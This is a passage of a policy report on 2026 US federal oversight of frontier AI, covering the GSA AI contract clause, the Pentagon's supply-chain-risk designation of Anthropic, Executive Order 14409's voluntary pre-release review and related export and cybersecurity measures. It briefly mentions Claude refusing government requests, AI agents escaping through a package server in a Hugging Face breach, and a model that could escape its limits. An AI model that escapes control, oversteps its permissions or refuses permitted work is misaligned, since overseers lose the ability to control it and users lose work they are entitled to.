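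OMB ended the general requirement for secure software attestation on January 23, 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". OMB also said the policy had neglected insecure hardware. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), each agency can now develop its own requirements and may still use the old form.

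Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, wrote that SAFECode, the industry software-security group he directs, had not found the form "especially burdensome". The group's main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework. A signed promise is weak evidence of good security, since nobody checked most of the forms, but it did give prosecutors a specific statement to test after something went wrong. An agency can get the same kind of statement through its own contract, but a small agency may lack the staff to write good terms or the size to insist on them.

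### GSA's AI contract clause

GSA has since written contract terms specifically for AI. It negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, so its standard clauses can affect many sales.

According to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*, the first draft, dated March 6, 2026, stated that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of its maker's discretionary policies, and would have given the government a license to use the system for any lawful purpose. The draft also barred AI components from non-U.S. companies. A developer that trained its model to decline certain requests might have had to remove those limits or stop selling through GSA.

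Industry objected, and GSA softened the clause in stages. The June draft scaled back the broad license and replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final text on September 28. It took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", a policy GSA can apply at once and later replace with a formal rule.

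The clause covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It does not cover a contractor's back-office use of AI. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describe the main duties and rights:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Security incidents that may affect government data | Contractor reports within 72 hours of discovery, then gives daily updates |
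| Material violations of the clause | Contractor reports within 72 hours of learning of them |
| Government data | Contractor may not train models on it without permission, and generally must keep it in FedRAMP-authorized services or agreed locations |
| Agents and other multi-step systems | Contractor provides a summary of recorded steps and an audit trail |
| Testing | Government may assess the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government" |
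| Suspension | Government may stop using the model at any time |

The testing right is the most useful of these for AI safety because it lets the agency examine how the model behaves, which FedRAMP mostly does not cover, and decide what to look for. The audit trail would help an agency find out why an AI agent deleted a file or sent a message it should not have.

Many agencies buy AI from a company whose product is built on a model developed by another company. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that such a contractor remains responsible even though it does not control the model, and may depend on the developer to learn of incidents and changes. The contractor will therefore want the developer to promise prompt notice in their contract. A small reseller may not get that promise, because developers often sell access on non-negotiable standard terms and the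 final clause requires terms to flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

The clause shares FedRAMP's main limit. If the developer's model broke into a city's water utility, the clause would not require a report unless the incident also threatened government data. It also does not cover models the government has not bought, including unreleased ones.

Using procurement for safety is risky because an agency that can demand safeguards can also demand their removal, as GSA proposed to do in March 2026.

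### Kaspersky and the exclusion statutes

The government can exclude a supplier as well as set terms for it. In September 2017 DHS used a binding operational directive to give agencies 90 days to start removing antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Moscow company. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, and officials feared that the Russian government could exploit that access with or without Kaspersky's help. DHS did not need to prove that Kaspersky had done anything wrong, but it let the company respond in writing before the removals began. That December, Congress banned Kaspersky products from federal systems by statute.

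Kaspersky sued over both measures. It argued that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. In November 2018 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled that the statutory ban was a reasonable precaution for federal networks and not a punishment. It also ruled that the company could not challenge the directive, because the statute would have kept its products off those networks anyway.

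Kaspersky lost very little revenue directly from the directive. It valued its federal licenses at under $54,000, about 0.03 percent of its U.S. sales. It could still sell to the American public until 2024, when the Commerce Department banned new sales under rules about technology from foreign adversaries. Those rules would not cover an American AI developer.

Congress has also passed two laws for excluding risky suppliers from particular purchases. Their wording differs in ways that later decided a case.

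| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018 |
| Who may use it | The Defense Department | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
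| Warning to the supplier | None required, but the department must notify Congress | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless urgent national security interests require action first |

FASCSA also allows broader exclusion orders. According to Lawfare, a government-wide ban would require separate orders from the secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence.

### The designation of Anthropic

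Anthropic had been a favored supplier, with a Top Secret facility clearance as well as the FedRAMP clearance and, from July 2025, a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The dispute began that fall, when the department asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

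The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump posted on social media that every agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

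Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had blocked or canceled Claude. Afterward, in early March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under both statutes. In a four-page memorandum giving its reasons, the department warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations and cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

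Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| Date (2026) | California case (section 3252) | D.C. Circuit case (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Judge blocks the designation and both directives for the time being | |
| April 8 | | Court declines to suspend the designation |
| August 27 | Judge rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| September 25 | | Court upholds the designation, 2–1 |
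| October 13 | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| November 18 | | Government opposes a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing. She also ruled that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk. By then the government had backed away from its main technical claim. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down Claude once it is running on the department's systems. The department also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The judge added that section 3252 does not let the secretary stop contractors from dealing with a company on unrelated work.

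The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a different definition. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so the department could reasonably fear that it would train later versions to refuse tasks the military needed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited instances of Claude refusing government requests, which Anthropic had since resolved.

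The department's concern is serious, because a military that builds a model into its operations needs to know that the model will do the job, and tests cannot rule out every hidden behavior. But the department could have addressed this concern by choosing another supplier, which nobody disputed it was free to do. Anthropic's lawyer made this point to the D.C. Circuit in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

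The two readings of the statutes can both be correct, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary" and "manipulate" can describe honest conduct. Anthropic can reasonably reply that "otherwise manipulate" follows a list of hostile acts and so should mean something similar. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because the D.C. Circuit rejected a retaliation claim based on the same events that persuaded Judge Lin.

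In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, since it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018. In *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Foretek (2026) reports that the government opposes rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. As of early December, the court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear it.

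For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

### Using security powers to change a developer's policies

The department did not get what it first asked for, because Anthropic kept both restrictions. It also lost a model whose "exquisite capabilities" Hegseth had praised at the February meeting. Exclusion is useful mainly as a threat, because a developer that has already been excluded has less reason to give in.

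The threat is also hard to believe when the government needs the product. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, officials discussed working with the company on the model, and the NSA and NASA reportedly began using it. Judge Lin treated the discussions as evidence that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

An administration that wanted stricter safety measures could try the same method, for example by excluding a developer that refused outside testing. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, it would not have to show that the developer had bad intentions. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That may overstate the ruling, but every frontier developer trains its models to refuse something, so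 the court's reasoning could apply to any of them. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint and adds that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain.

Even this broad reading fits some AI risks better than others. The definition clearly covers the risk that "any person", such as a foreign spy, will tamper with a model whose developer guards its weights badly. It is a poor fit for a model that escapes its limits by itself, because nobody has manipulated the model and the model is not a person.

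Officials would also have to be careful in their public statements, because Judge Lin relied heavily on posts by the president and Hegseth. If an agency excluded a developer for poor safety while officials attacked its chief executive for opposing regulation, the developer could bring the same First Amendment claim. An agency could defend an exclusion much more easily if it gave the developer notice, considered its response and cited specific test results.

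The government's actions also harm safety research. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that these actions discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks. The government depends on these people to tell it what models can do, and some may now keep quiet.

### How much federal money is at stake

The government's direct purchases are small compared with a frontier developer's revenue. Anthropic's agreement with the Defense Department had a $200 million ceiling and was worth at most $100 million a year. That is roughly 0.7 percent of the company's sales, which it reported in February 2026 were running at about $14 billion a year. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling in 2025. The $1 offers brought in almost nothing, though developers presumably hoped that agencies would pay full price later. Total federal spending is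 hard to calculate because agencies buy many models through cloud companies and resellers.

Anthropic feared a much larger loss from the designation. It estimated that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers expressed doubts to the company. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration.

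These figures are Anthropic's own, from a lawsuit in which it stood to gain by showing harm. They are still plausible, because large companies that sell to the Pentagon also buy a lot of AI for their own use. But the lawful part of the threat was much smaller than the part that frightened customers. Most of this pressure came from Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors, which Judge Lin found unlawful. The Justice Department had already told her court that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude on other work, according to an update from the law firm Wiley Rein, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

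Federal buying power is probably enough to obtain terms that developers can easily meet, such as prompt incident reports, audit trails and a right to test the models an agency uses. Developers may also value federal work for non-financial reasons, such as access to classified threat information and the reputation that comes with a security clearance. But a developer is much less likely to delay a major model for a contract worth 1 percent of its sales.

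## The June 2026 executive order on frontier models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking frontier developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. He offered no contract in return and threatened no penalty for refusing. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced a model that was unusually good at hacking.

### Claude Mythos Preview

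Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited its release because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The announcement caused alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington, according to *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Prairie Public, 2026). The same ability is useful for defense because a company that finds a flaw first can repair it. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected companies and governments early access to their most advanced models to help them prepare.

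Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, though an attacker who can run a model many times does not need every attempt to succeed. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not prove that the model could take over a well-defended company.

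### What the order asks and of whom

Trump gave agencies 30 or 60 days for most of the work. The main tasks, from the text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), were these:

| Who | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Issue directives to secure civilian agencies' networks, and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate | July 2 |
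| Treasury, consulting the NSA and CISA | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws with AI companies and infrastructure operators | July 2 |
| Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, and a voluntary framework for reviewing models | August 1 |
| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | No date |

CISA met its deadline with BOD 26-04, the directive on repairing software flaws.

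The review applies to a "covered frontier model", a term the order leaves for the NSA to define. The process has four steps:

1. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the level of hacking ability at which a model is covered.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that level.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
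4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help infrastructure companies strengthen their defenses.

The order's 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. Many news reports described it as a period before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. It gives officials no power to delay a release if they find a problem.

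In the first step, the NSA can assess a model and label it as covered whether or not the developer agrees, and it need not share the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). The threshold for coverage is classified. By contrast, the European Union publishes its criteria for classifying AI systems by risk, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes.

The benchmark measures only hacking ability. This is a suitable way to assess the risk of attacks that use AI, and hacking ability also affects how much damage a model could do if it escaped. But the NSA could rate a model's hacking ability correctly without learning whether the model tends to exceed its instructions.

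### Which parts could have been mandatory

In the order, Trump cited no specific statute as a source of power over developers, only the usual general phrase about the Constitution and the laws of the United States. In section 3(c), he also denied that the review authorizes any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. He gave up real power there only if existing statutes would have supported such a requirement.

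| Part of the order | Could a statute support an order to developers? |
|---|---|
| Directives on federal networks, section 2(c) | No. FISMA makes them binding on civilian agencies only |
| Clearinghouse, section 2(d) | Perhaps for information about flaws, under the Defense Production Act, but not for repairs |
| Benchmark and label, section 3(a) | The NSA needs no such power to test models it can already obtain, but the label creates no duties |
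| Telling the government about a model in development, section 3(b)(i) | Probably, under the Defense Production Act |
| Giving the government early access, section 3(b)(ii) | Doubtful. The act lets the president put government purchases first, but applying that to an unreleased model would be new |
| Waiting up to 30 days, section 3(b)(ii) | Not for releases to Americans. Export controls might delay access for foreigners |
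| Choosing the first customers, section 3(b)(iii) | Again, only where the customers are foreign |
| Prosecuting hackers who use AI, section 4 | Yes. Criminal law already applies to developers, but the main hacking offenses require intent or knowledge |

The strongest basis for a mandatory rule was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information about industries that matter to national defense. Biden used it in his 2023 order to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, protections for model weights and safety test results. Anyone who willfully refuses a demand under the act can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. No court ruled on whether the act covers such reports, and after *Loper Bright*, judges would not have to accept the government's reading. Congress must also renew the act periodically.

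Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his June 2026 order did not revive its reporting duty. That was a policy choice, because he could at least have tried to revive it. The 2026 order lacks a compulsory test or waiting period mainly because no statute clearly authorizes either for a model sold to Americans. Prairie Public similarly concludes that any regulation would have to come from Congress.

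CISA's and TSA's powers would not have filled the gap either.

### The export order to Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department compelled Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to get around the models' safeguards. The company considered these workarounds minor and common to other models.

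Commerce used its power to "inform" a single company, by private letter, that it needs a license to export something. Commerce can use this power quickly, and willfully violating export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. It had often sent such letters about computer chips going to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

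The legal basis for the letter is weak. A company can "export" technology without sending it abroad by releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. But someone who uses a hosted model sees only its answers, not its weights or code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce's rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

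Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory with access can distill a model from its answers. That is a real risk, but the export rule on releases to foreigners in the United States already exempts compiled software, which poses a comparable risk because an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review also considers the president's economic sanctions powers, which reach some cloud services but fit even less well because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials". A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on June 23.

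The letter does not strictly contradict section 3(c), which limits only what that section authorizes, and Trump left agencies' other powers untouched. But a developer reading the order on June 2 would hardly have expected a license requirement before mid-June.

For the water utility, this power comes closer to an off switch than anything CISA has. If the developer's model were already inside the utility's control systems, Commerce could try to cut off foreign users within a day, and the developer might shut the model down for everyone, as Anthropic did. But if the attacker were American, or the model were acting alone, an export order would not apply by its terms, and whether the model was shut down would depend on how cautious the developer was.

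### Why the White House settled on a voluntary review

The administration considered going further. In early May 2026 there were reports that it might require a review before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A later draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model. Trump was due to sign an order that month but postponed it hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way. Straight Arrow News' *New executive order asks AI companies to share models with Trump admin* reports that he said "We're leading China" and did not want to endanger that lead. Many AI companies also wanted a shorter review, industry sources told Gold. The final version cut the period to 30 days.

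Competition is a reasonable argument for a short review, because a developer can lose customers in a month and Chinese laboratories would not have to wait. It is a weaker argument against making the review mandatory. If every American developer had to undergo review, at least no American rival could gain ground on a cautious company by skipping it.

Speed is a better argument for starting with a voluntary system. The White House said it finished the framework by August 1, within the 60 days Trump had allowed. CIRCIA's reporting rule was still unfinished more than four years after Congress passed the law. A mandatory review would have needed a new statute and probably new regulations, and several generations of models might have come out before those were in place.

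Voluntary testing had also worked to some extent. The Commerce Department's testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave the center versions with fewer safeguards so that it could see what the models were capable of, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. A company required by law to cooperate might hand over only what the law specified.

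### What a voluntary review can miss

A developer can decline to take part, or take part only when the timing suits it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this as a possible gap, and adds that the definition may cover too few models and the review may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models and software flaws in federal systems would create a tempting target for hackers.

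The review's greatest weakness against loss of control is probably its timing. The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, but the developer may have been running it internally for months by then. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach was still unreleased. OpenAI had presented the capabilities of the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the government in June, before its first limited release. But even a good review of that model might not have covered the package server through which the agents escaped.

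On the day of the order, OpenAI published a paper calling for stricter rules, with mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI was motivated by business interests as well as safety concerns, since large companies can afford such reviews more easily than small ones. This is a good reason to design a mandatory review carefully, but a weak reason to doubt that one is needed.

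Others worry that the review is voluntary only in name. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that developers have no choice about being labeled. The label alone carries no penalty, but it could affect how officials, customers and insurers treat a model. The export order gave developers another reason to cooperate, because it showed what the administration might do to a company it was unhappy with.

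### Which companies and models have taken part

The clearest known effect on a release came before the framework existed. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request and shared the partners' details with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI described the limit as temporary, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

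The same day, Anthropic said the government had let it restore access to Mythos 5 for some trusted American organizations. Officials were reportedly close to allowing Fable 5's return as well. Anthropic had acted under a legal order and OpenAI after a request, but both gave their most capable models to a limited group of customers known to the government.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. On August 4, the White House presented the finished version to a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so the public could not read what the companies had agreed to.

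The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a detailed account of how the NSA tests hacking ability might help hackers. Hiding the rules on confidentiality, access and the choice of partners is harder to justify, and the order did not classify the framework. A small developer that was not at the meeting would have trouble deciding whether to join, and might not know that its next model was likely to qualify.

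In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participants (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner described it as a de facto licensing system and asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

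The companies' agreement suggests that open refusal is rare. But no official list of reviewed models appears to exist, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review under the framework has led a developer to delay or change a model, or has prevented a disaster.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse

The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. It is meant to keep organizations from duplicating each other's searches for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (White House, 2026) states that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in reports from several industries. It works under the agencies' existing powers, so it cannot make a company report a flaw or install a patch.

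When the clearinghouse launched, it was unclear how companies would join or how the government would protect the information they shared, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). Funding was also uncertain, as the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

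Gold Eagle could help the water utility before an attack. If a frontier model found a flaw in a common pump controller, the clearinghouse could confirm it and press the manufacturer for a patch. The utility would still have to install the patch, perhaps on equipment it cannot easily take offline.

### The outages of autumn 2026

Installing patches quickly also carries risks. In autumn 2026, a series of outages hit American companies and agencies. Microsoft's services were down for almost a day, and the Federal Aviation Administration ordered a nationwide ground stop that disrupted more than 18,000 flights, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration has replaced its cybersecurity chief*. Problems at Chase restricted customers' access to banking, and a failure at the NSA disrupted classified communications.

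A Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times put the blame on patches meant to fix flaws that AI had found. The explanation is plausible. Companies normally test a patch on a few machines before installing it everywhere, because changing working software can break it. If AI models find more flaws, and attackers can exploit them sooner, companies have less time for those tests.

The public evidence for this is thin, however. The administration denied there had been a cyberattack and said that upgrades and patches were the likely cause, according to ABC Audio's *White House replaces national cyber director amid widespread tech outages* (2026), but it did not publicly link those patches to AI. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said nothing connected the failures, and Trump called them "individual events". The aviation agency was still investigating the cause of its own problem, according to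 The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time*. Several of the outages may have had ordinary causes and drawn attention because they came close together.

It is also unclear whether the June order contributed. BOD 26-04's three-day repair deadline is unlikely to have caused the outages, because it did not apply until December 7 and never covered private companies. Gold Eagle may have handled some of the flaws, but no public account appears to connect it to a patch that failed. If the press reports are right, the clearinghouse should give as much attention to testing patches as to issuing them quickly.

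### A new cyber director and proposals for mandatory review

In November 2026, during the outages, the White House replaced National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with Kirsten Davies. Cairncross had carried out much of the June order and had clashed with other officials and technology companies over how to increase oversight without burdensome regulation. IBTimes UK's *Trump Replaces Cyber Chief as Stephen Miller Reportedly Pushes Him Out* quotes a White House official complaining that Cairncross lacked strong cyber credentials, while other sources called his departure amicable.

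Davies has far more technical experience, including as head of information security at Unilever. But she took the job as acting director, and several senior officials had already left the office. One of them, policy adviser Thomas Lind, joined OpenAI in October. The director helps set the threshold for covered models and advises on the framework, so the change of director could affect how the review works even though the order's text is the same.

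As of early December 2026, neither Trump nor Congress appears to have made the review mandatory. The Congressional Research Service mentions a 2025 House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. It also describes a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency and security testing for frontier models.

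The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force, which followed in the fall, did not make the review mandatory either. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, and some of them consider the administration too deferential to technology companies. They could pass a law requiring the review more easily than the current Congress could, but Trump could veto it.
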